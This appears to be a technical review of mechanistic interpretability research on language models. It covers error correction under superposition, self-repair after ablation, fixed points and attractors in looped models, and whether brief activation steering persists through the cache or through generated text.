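Researchers commonly assume that language models represent more features than an activation has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes storing features this way from computing with them. In both cases the feature directions cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature makes some absent features appear slightly active.

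Each overlap is small, but the overlaps add up. In 4,096 dimensions, 100 random features active at strength 1 typically produce a false signal of about 0.16 along the direction of an inactive feature. A layer that computes new features from such signals passes on the errors and adds its own. The model could keep these errors from accumulating by setting weak signals to zero, for example all those below 0.5.

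This kind of clean-up would affect pushes of equal length differently depending on their direction. A push of length 0.6 along one absent feature exceeds the threshold and remains. If the same push is split evenly between two absent features at right angles, each receives only about 0.42, and the layer erases both. A model that corrects errors this way should be more sensitive to a push along a single feature than to an equally long push spread across several.

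In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel looked for a related effect and found that pushes toward other real activations changed the output more than random pushes did. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result because Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* introduced a better baseline for random pushes. The difference Heimersheim and Mendel found may largely reflect their weaker baseline.

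Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the prediction about mixtures. They built directions for 33 concepts, such as gender, wealth, French or a programming language, from the average difference between at least 30 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 toward one direction or a mixture of two, and measured the distance from the reference run at the second-to-last layer. They repeated this for 30 short web texts and took the median. The edge of the plateau is the angle at which this distance crossed a threshold, which they set for each pair of directions at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.

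To quantify the difference between single directions and mixtures, they modelled the response to a push $v$ as

$$R(v)=F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\Big),$$

where each $f_i$ is a feature direction of length one, $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it and $F$ is some function of the total. They then estimated the exponent $p$ from the edges of the plateau. If $p=2$ and each direction is measured against its own threshold, a mixture reaches the edge at the same length as a single direction. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to be longer, by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$ for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions. The last column of the table gives this factor as a percentage.

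| Source of the directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Extra length needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Search for directions with a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
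| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

These results are for Gemma 2 9B, but the exponent for contrasting prompts was also above 2 in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. Its mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all models and changes to the set-up. As the researchers rotated the concept directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

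The exact value of $p$ matters less than whether it exceeds 2. With $p=2$, the sum inside $F$ is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the activation has dimensions. If there are more features than dimensions, the sum therefore cannot be more sensitive to every feature than to mixtures of them.

The effect is consistent but small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that their directions only roughly match the model's real features, which would push the estimated exponent toward 2. They tested this in a small artificial network that removes noise from its input and whose features they knew. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features. For directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones, it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for language models. Imperfect directions could therefore explain the low exponents,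 but weaker correction would lower them too.

A direction with a high exponent $p$ is also not necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest $p$ found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that plateaus could result from broad basins of attraction, or from a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface on which natural activations lie, rather than from the correction of separate features. Their experiment does not show whether the displacement shrinks, because they compared it with the largest response along each direction, not with the original perturbation.

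### Components that compensate for one another

Researchers often study what a component does by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, an average or its output on unrelated text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with missing parts. Such self-repair happens while the model processes a single token, unlike the corrections that a steered model sometimes writes in its text.

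Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads. The final residual stream is the sum of all components' outputs, and the model converts it into a logit, or score, for each possible next token. If $C_i$ is the output of component $i$ and $w$ is the vector that converts the stream into the logit of the correct token, the component's direct effect is $w\cdot C_i$. It counts only what the component itself adds to the logit and leaves out its influence through later components. The amount of self-repair is

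$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit and the ablation reduces this to zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

In tests on several model families, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than compensated for the removed head, so the model did better without that head.

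Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, and dividing by the smaller scale $S'$ amplifies everything that is left. If no later component responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

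With a logit of 10, a loss of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The self-repair is 0.19, although no component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda calculated the self-repair due to normalisation as a share of the head's direct effect, but they describe the result as possibly 30% of self-repair. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair. They also used only the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, and capped the share for each token between 0 and 100%. They advise treating the number as a rough indication.

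Rushing and Nanda give no comparable total for the other components, but they found that a few MLP neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. Many of these neurons normally counteract the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their combined contribution is 0.3. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. They call this anti-erasure.

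Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that this standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They then varied these neurons' signal in steps instead of deleting them. At a dose of $\lambda=1$, the neurons had their normal activation; at $-1$, they had the activation from a matching statement with the opposite answer; and at 0, their activation was halfway between the two.

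If a later component only switched on after a loss, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. In 68 of 81 later directions, it instead followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the coupling, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the dosed neurons. The coupling was negative in 52 of the 68 directions, so those directions opposed the signal even in the undisturbed model. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of the response range.

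Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they audited to normalisation. This is consistent with the earlier 30%, because replacing a neuron's signal with its opposite does not necessarily shorten the stream the way removing a head does. They studied a single task and selected directions connected to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of opposing directions may differ elsewhere.

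Heads that oppose a prediction can compensate for damage by opposing it less, but only until their opposition reaches zero. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the first ten retrieval heads of Pythia-410M one at a time. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token that the model already favours, gradually lost their effect, and almost none of it was left by the tenth removal. Meanwhile, the contribution of backup heads increased.

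The backup heads seem to work differently from the suppression heads. When the experimenters left the retrieval heads in place but removed their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads, the suppression heads suppressed less, but the backup heads barely responded. The backup heads may therefore respond to a signal that reaches them through other components, in which case the loss of direct inhibition from the retrieval heads would not explain their behavior.

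*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much a backup head contributes to the repair. It removes the main heads twice, once with the backup free to respond and once with its output frozen, and compares the model's performance. A score for finding such backups in advance agreed in direction with this measurement in 11 of 12 test cases.

Self-repair can keep an answer stable without any attractor. In the example of the head and the neuron, 30% of any change in the head's contribution reaches the logit, whether the contribution rises or falls. The neuron does not restore the head's output or return the logit to a stored value.

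### Testing whether the state returns

To tell these mechanisms apart, a researcher has to measure the output and the internal displacement, including the displacement's absolute size and its component along the original perturbation.

| Mechanism | Internal displacement | Output | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractor | Shrinks after any push within the basin | Recovers along with the state | Start from several displaced states and check whether they converge |
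| Stable region | May shrink, persist or grow | Barely changes until the state crosses a boundary | Compare the final displacement with the original push |
| Error correction | Shrinks if the push is weak along every feature, but can persist if it is strong along one | Changes mainly when a feature survives | Compare single features with mixtures of equal length |
| Self-repair | Remains, and compensating components may add to it | Recovers partly | Freeze the later components at their normal outputs |

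Error correction is the closest of the three to an attractor, since it can undo a small push to the state. But it would keep any combination of sufficiently strong features, so a push that adds one strong feature would lead to a new, equally clean state. The categories can overlap. For example, a plateau may be the visible result of error correction.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, provide some of the most direct evidence on the displacement itself. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's output, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they scaled up one layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's opposing output grew roughly linearly.

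They then used the Jacobian $J$ of a layer to see which directions it opposes. If a push $d$ is an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the layer turns it into $(1+\lambda)d$, so an eigenvalue of −1 removes the push and one of 0.5 makes it 50% longer. For layers that opposed their predecessor, the eigenvalues along the strongest directions of the predecessor's output clustered near −1 and 0.5. For other layers, they clustered around zero, which leaves a push unchanged. Some pushes therefore vanish within a single layer, while others in the same activation grow.

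However, Patrawala and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues from the average of $J$ and its transpose. This gives the correct change along the push but leaves out anything the layer adds at right angles to it, so a sideways displacement can remain even at an eigenvalue of −1. This cancellation also cannot be the general cause of plateaus, because the GPT-2 models have plateaus but did not show it.

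No single experiment has applied the full test. The teleportation experiment followed the state in only two dimensions, the plateau studies mostly relied on relative distances, and the self-repair studies measured effects on the output. The plateau studies usually perturbed the last token and measured the effect at that position, but a perturbation that leaves the next prediction unchanged may still affect later tokens through the cache.

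## Models that repeat the same layers

An ordinary transformer applies each layer once, so its state cannot settle under a single rule. A looped language model sends the state through the same block of layers many times before it predicts a token. Because each pass applies the same update rule, the model can have fixed points and attractors in the strict sense.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two ordinary layers first turn the text into vectors $e$. A core of four layers then updates a state $s$, which starts as random noise:

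$$s_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad s_{r+1}=R(e,s_r).$$

Two final layers turn the last state into a prediction. The number of loops varied randomly during training and averaged 32. At 32 loops, the state passes through 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

Huginn's core receives the embedded text $e$ again at every loop. In Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, the text enters only once, as the starting state. In a one-number version of Huginn's loop, $s_{r+1}=0.5\,s_r+e$, the state settles at $2e$ from any start, so the effect of a perturbation dies out but the text's influence remains. Without $e$, the state settles at zero, and the text's influence disappears along with the perturbation's. A loop like Ouro's can recover from perturbations and still distinguish between texts only if it has a separate attractor for each text.

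### Fixed points and cycles

A fixed point of the loop satisfies $R(e,s^*)=s^*$. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, use the standard condition for its stability,

$$\rho(J)<1,\qquad J=\frac{\partial R}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=s^*},$$

where the spectral radius $\rho(J)$ is the size of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue. According to a proof in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), such a fixed point does not depend locally on the starting state, but it still depends on the input.

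Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems. For each layer, they measured the distance between the state at every loop and the state at loop 128. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama approached their final states quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. The distance reaches zero at loop 128 whatever the model does, so the evidence for convergence is the early drop and the flat stretch after it. Ouro's steps also became small, but small steps alone don't show convergence, because steps of size $1/r$ at loop $r$ shrink toward zero and can still carry a state arbitrarily far.

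To count exceptions, Blayney and colleagues classified every token of the full test set. A token counted as settled if the cosine between its state and its final state was at least 0.95 in 90% of the loops. About 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle, and some of these states circled indefinitely. A long system prompt describing a persona raised the unsettled share to 0.14%, compared with 0.05% for padding of the same length. The researchers chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the percentages depend on them. A cosine of 0.95 allows an angle of up to 18 degrees, so a state on a small orbit would count as settled.

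When a model repeats a block of layers, its state can be the same at the end of every loop but still change within each loop. Suppose the block has two layers, $B_1(x)=0.5x+3$ and $B_2(x)=x-2$. If the state starts at 2, $B_1$ maps it to 4 and $B_2$ maps it back to 2, so it alternates between the two values forever. Blayney and colleagues prove the general case. If $B_k(\cdots B_1(X)\cdots)=X$, applying $B_1$ to both sides shows that $B_1(X)$ is a fixed point of the same layers when the cycle starts at $B_2$. Each layer can therefore have its own fixed point, and the state moves through these points in the same order every loop. A perturbation test has to compare the same layer across loops, because differences between neighbouring layers can remain after the state has settled.

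Blayney and colleagues also varied stability directly. They trained versions of Parcae with 140 million parameters, in which the state follows

$$x_{t+1}=\rho\,x_t+Be+\mathcal R(x_t,e),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the nonlinear part and $\rho$ a number they set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16. With $\rho=1$, the state kept growing when they ran more loops, and prediction got worse beyond the training range. With smaller values, both stayed steady up to 128 loops. The case $\rho=1$ is the identity term of an ordinary residual stream. However, $\rho$ controls only the linear part, so a value below 1 does not guarantee a stable fixed point.

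In untrained models, Blayney and colleagues found that supplying the input at every loop made most designs stable, while all designs without it were unstable. One unstable design seemed to converge by cosine similarity, but only because its state vector kept growing, so each update barely changed its direction. Dilution can therefore look like an attractor in looped models too.

### Running extra loops

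If a model reaches a stable fixed point that gives the right answer, extra loops should not reduce its accuracy. Ouro was trained with four loops and loses accuracy at eight. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it with a random number of loops and a penalty on $\|Jv\|^2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian and $v$ is a rough estimate of its dominant eigenvector. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

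| Loops | Ouro-1.4B | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 67.4% | 70.5% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 55.1% | 53.0% | 65.6% |

The method halved the drop in accuracy from extra loops, but accuracy still fell by almost nine points between four and eight loops. If the model's states had reached a fixed point, accuracy would not have changed. The stability training also sampled up to 16 loops, so this version, unlike the original Ouro, had been trained for eight loops. The result was clearer in a one-layer model that adds four-digit numbers. Its states converged, and its accuracy stayed at 100% however many loops it ran.

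*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) uses a solver to search for the fixed point instead of running a chosen number of loops. An ordinary transformer produces an initial state $y_0$, and a smaller network refines it by $y_{t+1}=T(y_t,y_0)$ until the relative change falls below a tolerance. In models with 140 to 770 million parameters, quality peaked after one iteration at test time, and $y_0$ was already nearly as good. Parcae needed about eight loops to plateau. The transformer had learned to produce states close to the fixed point, so an undisturbed run of this model shows very little about what would happen to a state far from it.

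Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also trained small versions with different starting states. The solver converged for 71.3% of tokens when it started from zero, 78.9% from random noise and 99.7% from the proposal. It converged for 12.4% when the network received the proposal only at the start instead of at every iteration. These are separately trained models, so the comparison does not show whether one model reaches the same state from different starts.

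### Different starts and pushes inside the loop

A run that has stopped changing shows little about the states around it. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) explains that once a run reaches a fixed point, skipping further loops changes nothing, and no measurement there constrains how the update rule acts on states the run didn't visit. The fixed point could even be a saddle, in which case a small push in an unstable direction would move the state away from it. Researchers therefore have to start the loop from a different state or disturb it before it settles.

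In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the starting state of eight models and compared the answers with those from undisturbed runs. They scaled the noise to the state's length. In the table, an overlap of 1 means identical text. The last column gives the distance between disturbed and undisturbed states at the last loop, divided by the distance at the first loop.

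| Model | Input at every loop | Overlap, noise 4 times | Overlap, noise 12 times | Overlap, noise 50 times | Last distance / first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped OLMo-2 | Yes | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71–0.91 |
| Huginn | Yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Parcae | Yes | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Ouro-2.6B | No | 0.00 | 0.01 | – | 0.96–1.02 |
| LoopUS | No | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9–10 |

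Models that receive the input at every loop kept roughly their usual rates of fluent and broken answers, even with the strongest noise. The other models produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times the state's length. Damage to the prompt would explain this threshold more simply than the edge of a basin, which it resembles. Ouro's starting state is the embedded prompt, so the noise damages the model's only copy of the question. Huginn receives the prompt at every loop and starts from a random state anyway, so the noise leaves the prompt intact. Huginn also rescales its state in every loop, so the noise's large size does not last beyond the first loop.

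The internal distances do not seem to shrink as much as an attractor would predict. Olszowiec and colleagues describe the three models in the upper rows as fixed-point solvers, yet Huginn's distance shrank by only 3% to 7% over 16 loops, probably because the models wrote their own text. Once two answers differ by a word, the test compares states for different words, which should not coincide. The overlap is also hard to interpret, because in Huginn it hardly depends on the strength of the noise. This is what one would expect if any change to the start occasionally changed which of two nearly tied words the model chose. Two undisturbed runs with different random starts would give the right baseline, but the team used the same start for every undisturbed run.

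In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) added noise with 10% of the state's length in the middle of the computation, then tracked the state's distance from the undisturbed run through later steps. A step is one pass through the repeated block, or one layer in an ordinary transformer.

| Model | Type | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Looped | 0.892 |
| Sona, before further training | Looped | 1.067 |
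| Sona, further training with a fixed number of loops | Looped | 1.069 |
| Sona, further training with varying numbers of loops | Looped | 1.053 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Ordinary | 1.011 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary | 1.060 |

At a factor of 0.892, the displacement halves about every six loops and falls to 16% after 16. Since Huginn keeps rescaling its state, a growing residual stream cannot explain the decline. This is the most direct evidence of an attractor in a language model of this size. Looping alone is not enough to make displacements shrink, because they grew in Sona, a model with 543 million parameters that applies its blocks eight times in all. Training Sona for 1,000 more steps with varying numbers of loops barely changed this, although that may be too few steps to change the dynamics.

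The factors for the two ordinary transformers are harder to interpret. Dau and colleagues measured absolute distance, which can grow just because the stream grows. They also mention that the push grew more than 80-fold over Qwen3's 28 layers, but a factor of 1.060 per layer would give only about 5-fold growth.

Park and Rusch went beyond asking whether the state returns and predicted how it would. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), they studied two small looped models that solve puzzles. Near a fixed point, they split the displacement into a slowly fading oscillation $o$ and a remainder $q$, restarted the model from

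$$s^*+q+\alpha\,o,\qquad \alpha\in\{1,\tfrac12,0\},$$

and let it run unchanged. To first order, the run should differ from the one with $\alpha=0$ by $\alpha J^k o$ after $k$ steps. The measured response in the rest of the state closely matched this prediction, as did the time saved by removing the oscillation. The saving can be large. If an oscillation shrinks by 5% per step and everything else by 30%, reaching 1% of the initial size takes about 90 steps with the oscillation and 13 without it. But in one of the models, suppressing the oscillation before the answer had settled reduced accuracy, so the slow motion was part of the computation.

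### Settling on a wrong answer

The end state can still be wrong. On the "carry" test in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026), Huginn's accuracy was 69% after eight loops but zero after 32 or more, when it gave the same wrong token for every input. Huginn was trained with an average of 32 loops. Dau and colleagues found, however, that its prediction loss on ordinary text barely changed between 16 and 32 loops.

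Puzzle models show how this can happen. In an example from *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), a looped model has one attractor at the correct solution and another at a wrong one. The state moves to whichever is nearer, with a sharp boundary between the two regions. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives computer-assisted proofs, for 51 selected cases in small Sudoku models, that a wrong attractor exists and that it disappears when a gradual change to the input makes it merge with an unstable fixed point. A perturbation test on such a model should therefore find a wrong answer that returns after every push, and measuring accuracy cannot replace measuring the state.

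### A case where the test should succeed

Huginn can serve as a positive control for perturbation tests across layers, meaning a case where the effect is known to be present. If a test cannot detect the return of Huginn's state, its failure to find an attractor in an ordinary transformer is weak evidence that none exists. The experiment by Dau and colleagues already includes such a control for small random pushes, since the same procedure detected shrinkage in Huginn but not in the Qwen models.

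The control also shows how sensitive a test has to be. If Huginn's four core layers contribute equally, each shrinks a push by only about 3%. At that rate, a push would lose about 16% of its length over six layers, which is how far Fernando and Guitchounts followed their teleported states in Llama. A test that short could easily miss a real attractor, and an apparent full recovery within six layers would be far faster than anything Dau and colleagues measured in Huginn.

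Huginn's constant rescaling makes it unlike most current models, so a test that works on it may still misclassify dilution as recovery in other models. The looped version of Llama would be a closer match because its stream isn't rescaled this way. Parcae models with different values of $\rho$ could provide a graded series. A sound test should show faster recovery at $\rho = 0.25$ than at $\rho = 0.75$, and no recovery at $\rho = 1$.

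Passing this control would not show that a test can detect a memory. Huginn's state returns because the core receives the same input at every loop, and a different input would move the fixed point. Each token also starts its loop from a fresh state, so the looped state itself does not persist across tokens. The recurrent sentiment networks, which have known line attractors, are a better positive control for persistence across tokens.

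## Brief steering and what carries its effect to later tokens

Researchers usually steer a model at every token it generates. Zhu and Zhu found that steering only one or five tokens, starting at the last prompt token, often kept much of the effect. They call this prefix steering. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. In three of the five tasks, they steered the model to refuse harmful requests, respond positively or respond politely. In the other two, the model solved mathematics problems and had to end with a line giving the answer, either in a LaTeX box or in plain text.

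For the first three tasks, they computed the steering direction from 100 examples with the desired property and 100 without it. For the mathematics tasks, they compared activations for 50 problems with and without a written instruction about the format. They then used 50 further examples to choose the combination of layer and strength that had the strongest effect while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy on a general test. The four available strengths ranged from 0.01 to 10 times the average length of an activation at that layer.

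Steering five tokens gave more control than steering one but generally preserved less accuracy. Full steering still had the strongest effect in some settings. Steering worked better than a written instruction for refusals and plain-text answers, while the instruction did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers. Zhu and Zhu suspect that the models tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, so a plain-text answer requires overriding that tendency.

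The mathematics tasks are the most interesting for studying persistence. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and it wrote the answer line only after its reasoning, long after the steering had ended. The early steering still affected the format of that line.

One steered token does not mean a small dose, however, because Zhu and Zhu chose the strength separately for each duration. They also give a formula for the trade-off within one attention head. Adding $\lambda r$ at a set $S$ of positions has roughly the same effect on the head as adding $\beta r$ at a single position $j$ if

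$$\beta=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$ before the division that makes the weights sum to 1. With 128 steered positions that receive equal attention and $\lambda=0.1$, the single push needs a strength of 12.8. Their results therefore show that steering can be short, but not that it can be weak.

### How one steered token can replace a prompt token

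Zhu and Zhu also proved that steering an existing token can, under certain assumptions, have exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. The head's output is an average of the values $v_i$, weighted by $a_i$. An additional prompt token $p$ would contribute a weight $a_p$ and a value $v_p$. The last existing token $t$ can make both contributions by itself if steering changes its weight and value to

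$$a_t'=a_t+a_p,\qquad v_t'=\frac{a_t v_t+a_p v_p}{a_t+a_p}.$$

Suppose $a_t=3$ and $a_p=1$. The steered token then needs a weight of 4, and its value must be three quarters of its old value plus one quarter of the prompt token's. A single steering vector can achieve both if some direction changes the token's attention weight without changing its value. Such directions should be easy to find, because a head typically compresses an activation with thousands of dimensions into a value with only about a hundred.

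The theorem covers one head in one layer. It holds all other activations fixed, including the one that determines the query, and leaves out normalisation and the encoding of token positions. Real layers have many heads, and there may be no single vector that works for every head. The match holds for later queries if they differ from the original query only in directions that leave the relevant weights in proportion. For other queries, the error is at most proportional to the distance from the nearest query that meets this condition. Measurements in OLMo 3 7B, with normalisation and positions included, followed the same pattern. Matching became less accurate with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens.

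The theorem makes it plausible that later tokens respond to one altered cache entry much as they would to an instruction. It does not show that prefix steering works this way, because the behavioural experiments used average directions, which only partly aligned with the vectors from the proof, and the proof leaves out the words the model writes under the influence of the steering.

### Separating the cache from the text

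Brief steering can affect later tokens through the text the model writes or through altered cache entries. These include the steered token's own entries above the edited layer and any later entries that depend on them. In one example from Zhu and Zhu, steering the last prompt token made the model begin its response with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse. A model that has just written "Sorry" will probably refuse even if the altered cache entries are restored to normal.

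The text could also explain the result on answer format. A steered model might mention the required format early, or write its intermediate results without boxes, and then continue in the same style.

Separating the two carriers requires crossing the two versions of the cache with the two versions of the text.

| | Original text | Text written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original cache | Reference run | Effect of the text alone |
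| Altered cache | Effect of the cache alone | Combined effect |

To measure the effect of the text alone, a researcher runs the steered text through the model without the vector, so that the model computes every cache entry normally. To measure the effect of the cache alone, the researcher adds the vector at the same token as before but forces the model to continue with the original text. All four cells must measure the same outcome, such as the probability of a plain-text answer on the last line.

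In a hypothetical example, this probability is 10% in the reference run, 70% with the text alone, 15% with the cache alone, and 80% with both. The text alone adds 60 percentage points, the cache alone adds 5, and combining them adds another 5. A large effect from the cache alone would be the first sign of a lasting internal state, although the model might still be reading the same altered cache entry at each later token.

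Other studies have filled some of these cells, mostly while investigating something else. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered a reasoning model away from double-checking its work. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) asked a model whether someone had added a concept to its earlier activations. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) asked similar questions about pain. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) steered a model at one token toward a particular type of question. Shih and colleagues edited a variable that a model used to track a sequence of moves.

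| Study | Neither altered | Cache only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Zhu | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Vitenko, cache test | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shih and colleagues, move tracking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Morise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for one token |
| Ferrara | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Ferrara filled all four cells, and in that study the steering covered a whole task and answer instead of a brief span.

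### Steered text with and without the altered cache

Vitenko added a vector to Qwen3-1.7B at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, scaled each time to the activation's length. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, this shortened the answers by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. To measure the role of the cache, Vitenko took 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) and ran the same text through the model twice, once with the vector and once without.

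About 1% of the tokens came directly after a steered paragraph break. The vector changed the probabilities of these tokens by a median factor of 793. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and their median factor was 1.00. The factor was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1% of these other tokens and exceeded 10 for only 30. With the text fixed, the altered cache entries therefore made very little difference to most tokens.

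But the test leaves out the tokens that matter most for this behaviour. The model starts double-checking its work at the beginning of a paragraph, with a word such as "Wait". Those tokens received a direct push, so the test could not detect any influence on them from earlier pushes. Steering only the first few paragraph breaks and measuring the probability of "Wait" at later ones would test for that influence. Small effects can also accumulate. A per-token factor of 1.004 rounds to 1.00, but over 1,000 tokens it makes the whole passage about 54 times as likely.

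Ferrara compared the same two cells, measuring what models report about themselves. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B, plus versions of the Qwen models that other researchers had trained to stop denying feelings. Ferrara added a direction for pain, sadness or fear at every token while the model read a neutral task and wrote an answer. In a new turn, the model had to say whether anything had changed, choosing between pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional character, and nothing.

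The model gave each report twice, once with an altered cache and once from the same text with no vector added. To alter the cache, Ferrara added the vector again while the model processed the earlier task and answer, but not while it processed the question. The two reports named the same category in 99.7% of the steered trials for Llama, 100% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 98.7% for the version of the 7B model with the additional training. Across these three models, three wordings and four strengths, there were 108 conditions with an injected emotion, each with 120 trials. In 106 of them, no trial produced the right emotion with the altered cache but not with the text alone. The other two conditions had one such trial each.

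The altered cache therefore added almost nothing to what the models reported. The text also added little, because the models nearly always chose "nothing" or a push without emotional character. Even in the condition where Llama named the injected pain most often, it did so in only 4 of 120 trials with the altered cache and in 3 with the text alone. With so few positive reports, the comparison cannot show whether the cache or the text matters more for a behaviour that steering does change.

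Both the text and the cache still carried information about the injected emotion. When an unsteered model judged the most strongly steered answers as a passage by someone else, it recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. With the altered cache, a simple classifier distinguished pain from sadness at the last token before the report with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the text alone. The information had therefore reached the point where the model forms its report, but the report did not reflect it.

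In one experiment, the altered cache did change the reports, making the models name pain less often, contrary to what one might expect. The models could press a button that, according to the prompt, would delete the user's files or photographs. After choosing to press it, Qwen2.5 7B named pain in 5.8% of trials with the altered cache and in 15.2% with the text alone. For the version with the additional training, the rates were 35.8% and 57.4%. A cache change can therefore have opposite effects in different situations, and averaging over many prompts could hide them.

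### An altered cache under unchanged text

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead kept the text fixed and altered the cache. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, they added a vector for a concept such as "love" or "death" at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a fixed first exchange. They then removed the vector, asked in a second fixed turn whether someone had injected a concept, and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

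Without further context, the probability rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, it rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Replacing the concept with random noise of the same length had almost no effect. Answers to questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the injection did not simply make the model say "yes" more often. But answers to questions on which people have common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. Part of the effect may therefore be a general influence on uncertain answers.

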